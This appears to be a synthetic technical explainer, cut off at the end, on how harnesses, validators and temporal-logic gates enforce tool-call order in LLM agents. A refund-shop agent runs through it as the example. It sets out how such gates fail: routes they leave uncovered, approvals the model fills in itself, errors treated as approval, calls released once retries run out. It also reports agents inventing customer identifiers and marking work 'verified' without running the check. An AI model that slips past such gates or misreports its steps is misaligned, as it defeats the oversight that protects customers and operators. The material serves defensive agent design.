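# Prompted and enforced tool-calling order in LLM agents, and what validators change

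## How an agent calls tools and where the order can be set

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is an LLM that runs in a loop. It proposes calls to tools, which are functions that look up a record, send an email or move money, and it reads what they return. An ordinary program called the harness offers the model the tools, runs the calls, logs them and controls when the loop ends. Much of the work companies give agents has steps that should happen in a certain order. For example, a shop should verify a customer's identity before it opens an order, and check that the order qualifies for a refund before it pays one.

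Developers can state the order of tool calls in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it, or build the order into the harness so that a call that comes too early does not run. In a common intermediate design, the order appears only in the prompt, but a validator rejects calls or results that lack a required earlier step. A validator is any check that decides whether a proposed call runs or a result counts. If it covers every route to the guarded action and rejects uncertain cases, the order holds in practice even though nobody programmed the sequence.

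### The tool loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The harness gives the model each tool's name, description and argument format. To call a tool, the model outputs a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. The harness runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which either requests another call or answers in plain text. *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for Anthropic's agent-building kit, counts each round trip as one turn. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call.

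An online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent has four tools, which the shop wants called in this order: `find_customer`, `get_order`, `check_refund`, `issue_refund`. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The harness sends the model the prompt, the four tool definitions and the message, and the model requests `find_customer` with the customer's email address. The harness runs the lookup and returns a customer number. Over the next three turns, the model requests `get_order`, which returns the order's contents and date, then `check_refund`, which returns that the order qualifies, and then `issue_refund`. Once the payment has gone through, the model writes the customer a short message without requesting another tool, and the run ends.

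That mechanism doesn't fix the order of calls. All four tools are on the list at every turn, and if the model requests `issue_refund` on the first turn, a harness this simple will pay the refund. One reply can also contain several requests, and OpenAI's *Function calling* advises developers to assume that it does. A model may request `check_refund` and `issue_refund` together, filling in the payment's arguments before `check_refund` has returned a verdict. OpenAI offers a setting that limits the model to one call per turn, which prevents it from requesting both at once.

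The trace is the harness's ordered record of the calls that ran, with their arguments and results. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) presents a language for writing rules about an agent's procedure. It writes each entry of the trace as c_i = (n_i, a_i, r_i, i), which gives the tool's name, arguments, result and position. To show why the trace matters, the paper compares two runs of an agent that answers questions about code. One run searches and reads files and the other retrieves nothing, but both end in the same answer. A refund agent's closing message can also mention a check that never took place, so a test of the order has to use the trace rather than the model's account of what it did.

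A run also ends if it reaches the harness's iteration limit, which is the maximum number of model turns, tool calls or retries allowed. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls such a limit a common stopping condition, but the company's agent kit sets none by default. When a developer sets one, the kit counts only turns that contain tool calls. A limit of four therefore gives the refund agent just enough turns to finish without mistakes, and a single wasted call leaves the refund unissued.

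### One rule in three places

The shop's most important rule is that `check_refund` must approve a refund before it goes out. The quickest way to set this rule is to add a sentence to the prompt: "Always run check_refund and wait for its approval before you call issue_refund." This sentence affects which calls the model is likely to propose, but not which calls the harness will run.

A developer can instead have the harness test the rule in code, just before the payment:

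```
before issue_refund(order_id) runs:
    if the trace holds a check_refund call for this order_id
       with the result "approved":
        run issue_refund
    else:
        refuse, and return "Run check_refund for this order first."
```

A pre-execution gate is a check that runs before a tool call does. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* explains how to add one in the company's agent kit. A developer registers a function that receives the tool's name and arguments before the call runs and can deny the call, with a reason. The model receives the rejection in place of the tool's result, and typically tries something else or reports that it cannot continue.

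The gate's condition needs to check more than whether `check_refund` appears in the trace, because the check may have ended in a refusal or concerned a different order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang et al., 2025) works through a retail policy under which the agent must identify the user before it does anything else. Its rule for opening an order requires that an earlier user lookup succeeded, that the order exists and that it belongs to the user the lookup returned. If the rule checked only tool names, a person could identify themselves honestly and then read a stranger's order.

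The harness can also leave `issue_refund` off the tool list until `check_refund` has succeeded. Microsoft documents this for its agent framework as a "gating pattern", in which the agent starts with only a reading tool, which later adds the writing tool. LangChain's *Dynamic tool calling in LangGraph agents* recommends changing the tool list when the user must authenticate before sensitive actions become available. LangChain's *Build customer support with handoffs* changes the agent's instructions along with its tools as a case moves between steps.

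Tool design can prevent some of the same mistakes without changing the list of tools. OpenAI advises developers to merge functions that always run in sequence. If the shop always runs `check_refund` straight after `get_order`, one tool can do both, so the model cannot swap them. OpenAI also suggests a refund function that doesn't ask the model for an order number. The program supplies the number it already has, so the model cannot check one order and refund another.

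### What can break each kind of order

Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, studied the source code of 40 open-source agent systems and graded each constraint by how strongly the program enforces it. Their scale runs from prompt-only through code-checked, the most common level in the code they read, to capability-bound. The program states a prompt-only constraint to the model but never verifies it. It tests a code-checked constraint and rejects or repairs violations. The model cannot violate a capability-bound constraint, for example because the program never exposes a tool to it. TradingAgents, a financial system in their sample, has a prompt that asks for at most eight market indicators with exact names, but its code checks only that the reply contains a tool call, so the limit and the names are prompt-only constraints. The program also gives an analyst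 just four tools, which is a capability-bound constraint because a prompt cannot add more.

The ranking reflects who or what can break the constraint. A prompt-only order fails whenever the model makes a mistake or is misled by text it receives. For example, a dishonest customer of the refund shop could write that a colleague has already approved the refund and that the agent should pay at once. A code-checked order fails only through a bug in the check. The same message may lead the model to propose `issue_refund`, but the gate checks the trace, finds no approval and blocks the call. According to Weng and colleagues, a capability-bound order does not fail.

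That last judgement assumes that the harness runs only the tools on its list. The list that the model receives and the code that runs the calls are separate parts of the program, and they can differ. Weng and colleagues found that Goose, a general-purpose agent in their sample, accepts names of tools it never offered. Under such a harness, leaving `issue_refund` off the list hides the tool without disabling it, and the refund still goes through if the model produces the name anyway. Their remedy is to have the code that runs calls reject any name outside the declared tools. "A bug in the check" also includes a condition that is too loose, a route that the check does not cover, and an error that the program treats as approval.

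A single procedure often mixes the levels, and each step is enforced only as strictly as its own check. Suppose the refund prompt lists all four steps, but the harness has only one gate, in front of `issue_refund`. If every tool runs exactly once, there are 24 possible sequences. The gate blocks the 12 in which the payment comes before the check. It allows the other 12, including sequences in which the agent opens the order before identifying the customer. The effective control flow is the set of call sequences that can run after the validator's refusals. Here, the only enforced rule is that the check comes before the payment, and the rest of the procedure remains a request to the model. Keeping `issue_refund` off the list until the check succeeds would reduce the number of refusals, but it would allow the same 12 sequences and protect the customer's data no better.

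### Precedence rules, completion duties and partial orders

The gate in front of `issue_refund` enforces a precedence rule, under which B may not run until A has run. Every `issue_refund` at position i in the trace needs an approving `check_refund` for the same order at some position j < i. The harness can test this before each call because the approval it requires must already be in the trace. It must do so before the call because no later call can undo a payment that went out unchecked.

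A completion duty is a rule that a step must have happened before the run ends. The shop may want a check on every refund request, including those the agent turns down. An agent that refuses a refund without running the check satisfies the precedence rule, because it never called `issue_refund`, but it breaks the completion duty. A gate on tool calls cannot catch this, because the agent could still run the check at any point before the run ends. Elkoussy and Perez divide their rules in the same way. A call that definitively breaks a rule can be blocked before it runs, while rules that something must eventually happen are evaluated after the run and affect only the score.

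A harness can act a little earlier, when the model tries to finish. A final-answer gate keeps the run from ending while required steps are missing. Anthropic's hooks include an event that fires when the agent marks a task as completed, and the documentation suggests using it to require passing tests before the task closes.

Many procedures also allow more than one sequence, even when people write them as a numbered list. For example, the refund agent could have a fifth tool, `get_delivery_status`, which needs a customer's order but which no other step depends on. It could run before the check, between the check and the payment, or after the payment. A gate that allowed only one fixed sequence of the five tools would reject two harmless ones. An order that puts some steps before others and leaves the rest free is called a partial order, and precedence rules express it directly, one pair of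 steps at a time.

The tianpan.co blog essay *Tool Call Ordering Is a Partial Order, Not a Set* argues that many ordering bugs come from dependencies of this sort that developers know but never write down. For example, an agent might notify another system about a record before creating it. Some dependencies hold only part of the time. An agent can refresh a login and fetch data in either order until the login expires, after which it must refresh first. The essay recommends declaring each dependency in the tool's definition, where the harness reads it. It does not measure how common such bugs are, but its argument for declaring dependencies does not rely on their frequency.

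### Scripted workflows, and why developers still use the prompt

In contrast to a prompt-only order, code can set the whole order, and the model then proposes no tool calls. The code runs `find_customer`, `get_order` and `check_refund`, then `issue_refund` if the verdict allows it. It calls the model only to extract the order number from the customer's message and to write the reply. Anthropic calls systems with predefined code paths "workflows" and reserves "agents" for systems in which the model directs its own tool use.

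Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-as-Code* that any procedure with a known structure belongs in a script. A model that chooses the next step draws it from a probability distribution, and small error rates compound. If each choice is right with probability p, independently of the others, then n choices are all right with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.99, this probability is about 96% for the four refund steps and 61% for a fifty-step procedure. The formula overstates the risk of failure from mistakes that an agent can notice and repair, such as a forgotten lookup, but it is about right for a payment.

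Qi and colleagues also report that their scripted design, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 86.8% of the tasks in OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, within 15 steps. The public leaderboard lists the same model at 72.1% with up to 100 steps. The two agents differ in more than what controls the sequence, so scripting may not account for the whole gap.

Qi and colleagues concede that one prompt can replace pages of code, which is the main attraction of model-led control. The prompt also handles cases that nobody planned for. If a customer asks about two orders, the agent has to repeat `get_order` and `check_refund`. If a customer asks what happened to last week's refund, the agent should look up the order and stop. A script needs a separate branch for each case, which somebody has to foresee, write and maintain. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*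 (2026) also describes model-led control as well suited to open-ended tasks, but warns that small variations in a model's output can change the steps it takes. Qi and colleagues do not dispute that exploratory work with no known structure may go better when the model leads.

An agent at a refund desk can safely vary the order of its lookups, but it must not issue a payment out of order. For a developer with little time, stating the order in the prompt and adding one check before `issue_refund` is an attractive compromise.

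## When a validator makes a prompted order binding, in theory

A validator can make a prompted order binding because a tool call has no effect until the harness runs it. Even if the model proposes `issue_refund` on its first turn, or ten times in a row, no money moves while the validator rejects the call. The validator therefore determines which sequences of calls can run. The prompt affects how likely each permitted sequence is and how many proposals the validator has to reject, but it cannot reliably rule out a sequence that the validator allows.

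The single gate in front of `issue_refund` left 12 of the 24 sequences in which every tool runs once. If a second gate refuses `get_order` until `find_customer` has succeeded, 6 remain. If a third refuses `check_refund` until `get_order` has succeeded, only the shop's intended sequence remains. The tools would then run in that order even if the developer deleted the numbered steps from the prompt, although the agent would probably waste more turns on refused calls.

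### Why the order holds, and when it does not

Every payment must pass the gate, which lets a payment through only if the trace contains an approval for its order. The trace contains only what the harness ran, so the approval was real. A payment therefore can't run without an approval for its order. This argument doesn't depend on the model or the prompt, so it holds even when the model misreads its instructions or a dishonest customer misleads it. However, it assumes several things about the harness, and the order stops being binding if any of them is false.

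The gate has to cover every route to the payment. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) makes the same point about a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The rule holds only if its definition of "send" includes every way of sending a message, and some of those may be hard to find. The refund agent might also have a tool that grants store credit, a database tool that can edit account balances, or a helper agent with its own tool list, and a gate in front of `issue_refund` blocks none of these. A check inside the payment service covers more routes than a check on one tool, because several tools may use the service.

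The gate also has to read the harness's own record. Suppose instead that the validator checks whether an `issue_refund` argument called `check_passed` is true. The model fills in that argument, so the validator tests only the model's claim. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, defines a gate for tool-using agents as a function of the calls that have taken effect so far and the call now proposed. Under that definition, a `check_refund` call that the harness refused does not count. The agent must also be unable to alter the record, a requirement Schneider calls isolation. If the harness kept its trace in an ordinary file, an agent with a file-editing tool could write its own approval into it.

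The gate has to treat errors as refusals. If the lookup in the trace times out and the surrounding code catches the error and runs the call anyway, the refund goes out unchecked. A `check_refund` call that crashed leaves an entry in the trace without a verdict, and the gate must not count that entry as approval. The drawback of failing closed is that an outage in the checking service stops every refund, including those that customers are owed.

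If the agent must complete a step before it finishes, the harness also has to control the end of the run. A final-answer gate can stop an agent from refusing a refund request it never checked, but only if the agent has no other way to reach the customer. An agent with an email tool can send the refusal before the run ends, without passing the gate.

Finally, the harness must not release the action when the model runs out of attempts. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested customer-service agents with a verifier that could reject proposals up to three times per turn. After the third rejection, their harness ran the last proposal anyway so that the test conversation could continue. They counted any resulting violations, so the rule did not hide failures. In a shop, the same rule would let an agent issue an unchecked refund after three rejections. One of the settings that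 Elkoussy and Perez tested, "block-and-warn", refuses a violating call once with a warning, but lets it through if the model repeats it with the same arguments. That may help a model that made a mistake, but it does not make the order binding. To keep the order binding, the harness has to end the run unfinished or pass the case to a person.

### Looking up a record or testing a format

Suppose `check_refund` returns an approval ID such as RF-204881, and `issue_refund` requires one. This requirement enforces the order only if the validator finds the ID in the trace and compares that entry with the proposed payment. If the validator tests only the ID's format, the model can make one up without calling `check_refund`.

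| ID supplied with the payment | Format test | ID appears in the trace | ID, order and verdict all match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, in the right format | Passes | Refused | Refused |
| From an approval for another order | Passes | Passes | Refused |
| From a check that found the order ineligible | Passes | Passes | Refused |
| From an approval for this order | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Only the strictest of these validators enforces the shop's rule.

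Invented identifiers were the most common violation in the retail tasks that Sah and colleagues ran. In one task, a customer did not want to share personal details, and the agent called the identity lookup with the name John Doe and the ZIP code 12345. The lookup succeeded, so a gate that searched the trace for a successful lookup would have passed this run even though the arguments were false. Sah and colleagues propose that the harness reject identifiers that do not come from earlier tool results. But an identity lookup often comes first, before there are any results to check against, so the gate would have to compare the lookup's arguments with the customer's messages.

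### Checking the result instead of the trace

Some validators check only the agent's final output. They make the prompted order binding only if the required steps are the only way to produce an acceptable result. Suppose the shop requires every closing message to state whether the purchase qualifies for a refund and which clause of the refund policy applies. A model with the policy in its prompt can write that message without calling `check_refund`, and it will often be right. Now suppose the message must also quote a random reference number that `check_refund` generates for that purchase, and the validator looks the number up. An agent that skipped `check_refund` then has no practical way to write an acceptable message, so checking the message is in effect checking the trace.

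Elkoussy and Perez measured how often agents give correct answers that their tool results do not support. They gave agents tools for reading files and asked where a code repository defines a function or class. With the default prompt, the model Qwen3.5-397B answered 49.7% of the questions correctly, but each of those correct answers included at least one identifier, path or number that was missing from the tool outputs. A validator that only compared answers with the correct ones would have accepted all of these.

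A result check also comes too late for some rules. If an agent opens another customer's order while processing a correct refund, it has already exposed that customer's data, and rejecting the agent's final message does not undo that. When only the outcome matters, as with code that has to pass a test suite, a result check is enough and a fixed call order adds nothing.

### What blocking can enforce

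The theory of such checks is older than LLM agents. Schneider studied mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop the program just before a step that would break a rule. Schneider models the rule as a security automaton, which has a set of states and a transition function. For each state and next step, the function gives the states that the automaton can move to. If there are none, the mechanism stops the program. For a single order, the refund gate needs two states:

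```
unchecked:  check_refund returns "approved"  ->  checked
            issue_refund                     ->  no transition: refuse
            anything else                    ->  unchecked
checked:    any call                         ->  checked
```

For many orders, the state is the set of order numbers with an approval.

Schneider proved that these mechanisms can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a finite beginning such that every run with that beginning also breaks it. The rule against paying without an approval is a safety property, because nothing that happens after an unapproved payment can repair the violation. A completion duty is not, because a run that still lacks the check can always include it later.

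A tool gate usually refuses one call and lets the model continue, whereas Schneider's mechanism ends the program. Schneider also considered this variant and found that notifying the program instead of stopping it does not enlarge the set of enforceable rules.

Temporal logic, which describes the order of events, expresses the precedence rule in one line:

¬issue_refund W check_refund

¬ means "not" and W means "weak until". The formula forbids the payment until the check occurs, or for the whole run if the check never occurs. Here `check_refund` stands for an approving check on the same order, so each order needs its own copy of the rule. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) writes a travel agent's rules this way. The agent may not book a trip until it has checked that trip's distance, so a check of Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

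The ordinary "until", written U, demands more than the weak one. It also requires the check to happen eventually, which logicians write with the operator F:

¬issue_refund U check_refund = (¬issue_refund W check_refund) ∧ F check_refund

A gate can enforce the part with W, but it works by blocking, which cannot enforce the completion duty in the part with F. In Schneider's electronic commerce example, once a seller has taken a payment, the only action an automaton allows is providing the service. The seller can still obey this rule by taking the money and stopping.

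The weak-until rule also lets a single approval cover the rest of the run, so the agent could pay the same refund twice. To prevent this, the automaton has to return to "unchecked" after each payment. The harness should mark the approval as used before it releases the money, since two simultaneous proposals might otherwise both pass on the same approval.

A gate cannot enforce even some safety properties. For example, a rule that no customer waits more than 48 hours for a refund is a safety property, because nothing can undo a violation once the deadline has passed. But refusing calls does not keep the deadline from passing. Schneider notes that a mechanism can enforce a limit on the number of execution steps, because it can stop the program from taking them, but cannot enforce a limit in seconds.

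Several gates together enforce all of their rules, so three separate checks can fix the full order of the refund steps. Extra strictness never breaks a precedence rule, but it can make the agent useless. A gate that refuses every call, for example, enforces all such rules. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) therefore requires a monitor to be both sound and transparent. A sound monitor ensures that whatever outsiders can observe obeys the rule. A transparent monitor preserves the meaning of runs that already obey the rule, so a transparent refund gate never refuses a payment that follows a valid approval.

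A final-answer gate brings part of the completion duty within reach by changing what the rule is about. It enforces "no accepted answer until the check", which is another precedence rule:

¬accept_answer W check_refund

This guarantees that the harness accepts no answer without the check, but not that the check runs or that the customer ever receives an answer. Anand and colleagues treat the end of the run as a call named `done`, which their system rejects while required steps are missing. The system stops rejecting it once the agent reaches a preset number of calls, so past that limit an accepted answer no longer proves that the steps took place.

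### Monitors that add or hold back calls

A harness can do more than refuse a tool call. *Edit Automata* compares monitors that can only halt a program with monitors that can also suppress single actions, insert new ones, or do both. The paper illustrates insertion with a San Francisco cable car, whose passengers must show a ticket before or after they board. If a passenger boards without showing a ticket, the monitor inserts the action of showing it to the driver.

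The refund harness could do the same. When the model proposes a payment too early, the harness runs `check_refund` itself and pays only if the order qualifies. Code then ensures that the check happens before every payment. This works only for steps the harness can perform, such as looking up an order. It cannot supply a customer's consent or a password it does not have.

A monitor that can both suppress and insert actions is an edit automaton. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* that edit automata can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. One such rule is that a receipt must eventually follow every payment. The automaton holds back each payment, lets the program continue as if the payment had gone through, and releases it when the program sends the receipt. If the program never sends the receipt, the payment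 is never released, so the rule still holds. Databases handle transactions similarly, making a group of changes visible only once the group is complete.

The proof assumes that the monitor can hold back an action while the program continues as if it had happened. Ligatti and colleagues point out that this fails when the program sends an email and needs the reply, because there is no reply unless the email is really sent. A tool-calling model often poses the same problem, since it reads the result of one call before it chooses the next. In a 2010 conference talk, Ligatti and Reddy proposed a model of monitoring that fits this case better, in which the monitor must answer each action before it sees another. Such a monitor can alter actions and results, so it is stronger than one that only halts the program, but it cannot postpone a decision indefinitely as an edit automaton can. *Edit Automata*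 contains a related result for programs that may attempt any sequence of actions. If the monitor must let each action of a valid run through before it considers the next, it can enforce only safety properties, even if it can suppress and insert actions.

Ray finds the same limit for LLM agents. A gate that allows or blocks an irreversible call before it runs can enforce exactly those safety properties that its memory can track, provided that the facts it uses are correct. Ray's example of a rule it cannot enforce is "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm". The gate cannot retract a payment that has gone out, and refusing the payment would also block an agent that was about to confirm. Letting the gate substitute a different call does not expand the set of rules it can enforce.

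A shop that needs the receipt can instead redesign its tools by splitting the payment into a cancellable reservation and a transfer that the gate blocks until the receipt exists. The requirement then becomes a precedence rule, although a run can still end with the money reserved and never sent.

### How violations become stalls

Suppose the harness has a gate for each of the four steps in the refund procedure, and the model proposes each step in order with probability 0.95. Without the gates, the probability that a run contains no violation would be 0.95⁴, or 81.5%.

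With gates, a wrong proposal uses up an attempt but does not execute. If the model gets three independent attempts per step, it fails a step only when all three are wrong, which has probability 0.05³ = 0.000125. All four steps succeed with probability (1 − 0.000125)⁴, so 99.95% of runs finish, and no run executes a violation.

Assuming independence is optimistic, because a model retrying after a mistake has the same instructions and nearly the same conversation as before. If it instead repeats the rejected call with probability 0.8 after each refusal, the probability of failing a step is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.032. The share of runs that finish is then 0.968⁴, or 87.8%. The other 12.2% stall, and there are still no violations.

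| Arrangement | Finish without a violation | Contain a violation | Stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 81.5% | 18.5% | 0% |
| Gates, three independent attempts | 99.95% | 0% | 0.05% |
| Gates, rejected call repeated with probability 0.8 | 87.8% | 0% | 12.2% |
| The same, but the third rejected call runs anyway | 87.8% | 12.2% | 0% |

In the last row, the gates release the action when attempts run out. Every stall becomes a violation again, so the gates prevent only about a third of the violating runs that the prompt alone would have allowed.

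In the same model, a good prompt is still worth writing when gates are in place, because it determines how much work gets done. If a poor prompt lowered the probability of a correct first proposal from 0.95 to 0.5, only 6.25% of runs without gates would be free of violations. With gates and three independent attempts, there would still be no violations, but the average number of refusals per run would rise from 0.2 to 2.9, and only 58.6% of runs would finish.

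These figures assume that the gates never err, that every step is equally hard, that a refusal at one step does not affect later steps, and that the run ends when a step uses up its three attempts. They also assume that the iteration limit leaves room for retries. Under a limit of four turns with tool calls, only 81.5% of runs would finish, the same share as were clean without gates. The repetition rate of 0.8 is illustrative rather than measured. If it stayed constant, allowing ten attempts per step instead of three would raise completion from 87.8% to 97.3%. Sah and colleagues expect little benefit from allowing more attempts, because in the runs that used up their attempts, the verifier rejected all three for the same reason.

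*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise concludes that blocking unsafe individual actions does not automatically ensure safe task completion. Ray proves that an agent's performance with a gate cannot, in general, be predicted from logs of it running without one. The proof uses two systems that behave identically until a gate refuses something. One then stops safely, while the other proposes a new violation. The two refund agents in the calculation differ in a similar way. Both have clean runs 81.5% of the time without gates, but with gates one finishes 99.95% of its runs and the other 87.8%. A developer can learn which kind of agent the shop has only by running it with the gates on.

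Refusals can even help an attack succeed when it would otherwise have failed. Ray ran 389 tasks containing planted instructions meant to hijack the agent, with and without a gate that used a small language model as its judge. The attack succeeded only without the gate in 34 tasks and only with it in 5. Ray takes those 5 as evidence that the gate's decisions changed what the agent did next.

Retries also matter more when the validator is a language model. A lookup in the trace correctly refuses a violating call however often the agent proposes it. If a judge misses 5% of violations, independently each time, at least one of three violating proposals gets through with probability 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. Allowing more retries therefore gives the agent more chances to finish but also makes it more likely that the judge will miss a violation.

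## Algorithms that enforce order and what is proved about them

### Declared prerequisites

A developer can enforce an order with a short list of prerequisites and a check at the point where the harness runs calls. Katta, in *Declarative Tool Prerequisites*, describes a small Python library that does this. For the refund agent, the developer would declare three prerequisites at startup:

```
graph.requires("get_order",    after=["find_customer"])
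graph.requires("check_refund", after=["get_order"])
graph.requires("issue_refund", after=["check_refund"])
```

Before each call, the harness looks up the tool's prerequisites and refuses the call if any of them is missing from the session's set of completed tools. The refusal message includes the missing tool's name so that the model can call that tool instead. After a tool returns, the harness adds the tool's name to the set.

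The set holds only tool names, so a `check_refund` call counts as completed even if it returned "not eligible" or was for a different order. `issue_refund` would pass in both cases. Katta leaves dependencies between values to the tools.

The library also doesn't work out indirect prerequisites. The three declarations still enforce the whole order, because `check_refund` cannot enter the set until `get_order` has. But the refusals give poor advice, because each one names only the direct prerequisite. If the model starts with `issue_refund`, the harness refuses and tells it to call `check_refund`, then refuses that call and names `get_order`, then refuses that one and names `find_customer`. A model that follows every instruction therefore gets three refusals before it makes a permitted call.

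### Arguments that only an earlier tool can supply

A shop can also build the calling order into the data by making `issue_refund` require an approval code that only `check_refund` generates. If `issue_refund` itself looks up the code and the purchase it belongs to, the rule holds even without a gate in the harness.

Comparing order numbers also prevents a guessed code from authorizing payment for an unapproved order, because no valid code exists for that order. Without this check, the tool would accept any unused approval for any order. If the shop had 5,000 unused approvals, a random guess would have a 1 in 200 chance of succeeding, since there are a million possible six-digit codes.

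In *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), a developer team describes its platform for scientific agents, which applies the same idea to checking derivations. The team had seen agents write "verified" in a record without running the verifier. The platform now accepts a verification stamp only if it can trace the stamp to a real tool call.

An argument can't enforce the order of tool calls if the receiving tool doesn't check it. Anand and colleagues found this problem in SOP-Bench, where one task is to register a patient. The agent should look up facts such as the patient's insurance status and pass the results to the registration tool, but the benchmark's version of that tool ignores its inputs, and so does the scorer. For one unguarded model, the registration inputs didn't match the lookup results in 68% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes. Anand and colleagues' guard blocks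 any registration whose statuses differ from the lookup results.

### Tool lists that change by stage

Instead of refusing an early call, the harness can compute the list of tools from the trace before each turn.

| Trace so far | Tools on the list |
|---|---|
| Empty | `find_customer` |
| Customer found | `find_customer`, `get_order` |
| Order opened | `find_customer`, `get_order`, `check_refund` |
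| Refund approved | All four |

If the harness rejects every call to a tool that isn't on the list, no tool can run before its stage. The harness should check calls against the list it sent the model at the start of the turn. If it updates the list between two calls in the same reply, an approval could unlock a payment whose amount the model chose before seeing that approval.

A list of tool names cannot distinguish between two calls to the same tool with different arguments. Once the check has approved one customer order, the agent can call `issue_refund` on any order, so the harness still has to check the arguments.

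The prompt also has to match the list of tools in the agent's configuration. According to *Research-Native by Construction*, a model keeps trying to call a tool that its prompt mentions but its configuration withholds, and the resulting failure looks as if the model is ignoring instructions. The paper's platform won't start an agent if its configuration grants a tool whose own settings deny that agent access.

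### Checking the trace before each call

A gate that reads the whole trace can test arguments, results and order together. In Elkoussy and Perez's system, AgentLTL, the harness adds the proposed call to a copy of the trace and evaluates the rules on that copy. The call runs only if it does not definitively violate an enforceable rule. Each rule's severity level determines whether a violation leads to a log entry, a warning or a block.

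A violation is definitive if nothing that happens later can repair it. A beginning of a run, u, is a bad prefix for a rule κ if every continuation v breaks the rule:

for all v: u · v ⊭ κ

AgentLTL's rule `Before(check_refund, issue_refund)` shows why the gate has to look for bad prefixes. The rule is true if the first `check_refund` call comes before the first `issue_refund` call, and false if either is missing, so it is false at the start of every run. A gate that blocked calls whenever a rule was false would refuse `find_customer`. AgentLTL allows that call because later calls could still make the rule true. It blocks `issue_refund` if the model proposes it before any `check_refund` call, because no later call could then make the rule true.

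This rule nevertheless captures the shop's policy poorly. When the harness scores a finished run, an agent that correctly turned a customer down fails the rule because it made no payment. The rule also compares only the first calls, so one check satisfies it for all later payments, even those for other orders. AgentLTL also accepts custom functions that read the trace, and a developer could use one to match each payment with an approval for its own order.

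A rule that something must *eventually* happen, such as a receipt after every payment, has no bad prefix, because later calls could still satisfy it. Elkoussy and Perez therefore check such rules only after the run has ended.

A deadline makes part of such a rule enforceable. Suppose the receipt must come within two calls of the payment. If the first call after the payment is something else, the gate can block any second call that isn't the receipt. But it cannot make the model send the receipt, because the model may stop calling tools.

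In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) prove when checks during a run agree with an audit afterwards. For a safety property, a finished trace breaks the rule if and only if some prefix had already broken it permanently, provided that the rule's assumptions about the environment held. An exact check of each prefix therefore catches every violation that an audit would find. For an "eventually" rule, every step can pass the checks and the audit can still find a violation. Their system, ContrAgent, lists the unmet duties when a session ends and tells the agent to complete them. If a rule requires a particular tool as the very next call, ContrAgent rejects any other call.

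### How AGENT-C tests a proposed call

AGENT-C, the system by Kamath and colleagues, uses a logic solver to decide whether a call may run. Its rule language has five forms, which the refund shop could use as follows.

| Form | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| `Forall` | No refund exceeds $500 |
| `Exists` | The run includes a refund check |
| `Before` | Every payment has an earlier approving check |
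| `After` | Every payment has a later receipt |
| `Seq` | The run contains a check and then a payment |

The shop's main rule is a `Before` rule. In AGENT-C's notation it would look roughly like this:

```
Before(issue_refund(order_id=o), True,
       c:check_refund(order_id=p),
       p == o && output(c) == "approved")
```

`True` means the rule applies to all payments. A developer could replace it with a condition such as a minimum amount. `output(c)` refers to the result of the earlier check. A `Seq` rule with the same two tools would be wrong for the shop because it requires a payment in every run, even when the customer is not entitled to one.

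Kamath and colleagues warn that combined rules can also require more than a developer intended. If one `Before` rule requires an eligibility check before every payment and another requires `get_order` before every check, the agent must call `get_order` even when a customer only wants to know whether the order qualifies.

Some rules depend on facts that are not in the trace, such as whether a refund would go to the payment method used for the order. Kamath and colleagues let tool developers supply read-only functions that look up these facts, and AGENT-C runs the relevant ones before it tests a call.

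The system translates each rule into first-order logic, which can express statements about all calls or about some call. The refund rule becomes:

```
for every position t:
    if call t is issue_refund for order o,
    then there is a position s < t such that
         call s is check_refund for order o
         and its result is "approved"
```

AGENT-C combines the rules with a formula that describes the trace so far plus the proposed call and leaves later calls open. It passes the result to Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of conditions on numbers, strings and other values can all hold at once. If the conditions can hold together, some continuation of the run would satisfy the rules; otherwise, the proposed call completes a bad prefix.

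Suppose the trace contains `find_customer` and `get_order`, and the model proposes `issue_refund`. The rule requires an earlier position to hold a check that approved the refund, but the formula already assigns both earlier positions to other tools. These conditions contradict each other, so AGENT-C rejects the call. If the model proposes `check_refund` instead, there is no contradiction and the call runs.

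If a rule requires a receipt after a payment, AGENT-C lets the run continue after the payment because the solver can still place a receipt at one of the open positions. When the model stops calling tools, AGENT-C adds an end marker, which rules out further calls. If the receipt is still missing, the conditions contradict each other and AGENT-C marks the run as ending in an error, but it does not ensure that the agent sends the receipt.

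### Backtracking and re-prompting

AGENT-C has two ways to get another proposal after a rejection. With an open-weight model, which developers can run on their own computers, AGENT-C has access to the probabilities of the next tokens (short pieces of text). It generates the tool name and then one argument at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, AGENT-C deletes it and generates it again. When the call is complete, AGENT-C runs the solver. If the call breaks a rule, AGENT-C goes back to the point before the tool name and lowers the chance of generating the same violation again.

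Companies that offer closed models do not give access to all of these probabilities, so for those models AGENT-C discards the whole call and sends the full prompt again. In a comparison on the same small model, backtracking used up to 54% fewer output tokens than re-prompting.

In the re-prompting algorithm as Kamath and colleagues write it, each new attempt starts from the same input. AGENT-C adds an explanatory error message to the conversation only after the model has used up a round of attempts, so a model with little randomness in its output may propose the same forbidden call several times in a row.

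### What the compliance theorem covers

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies with the rules and AGENT-C releases a call, the trace with that call added also complies. So every run that starts from an empty trace and reaches AGENT-C's safe end marker complies with all the rules.

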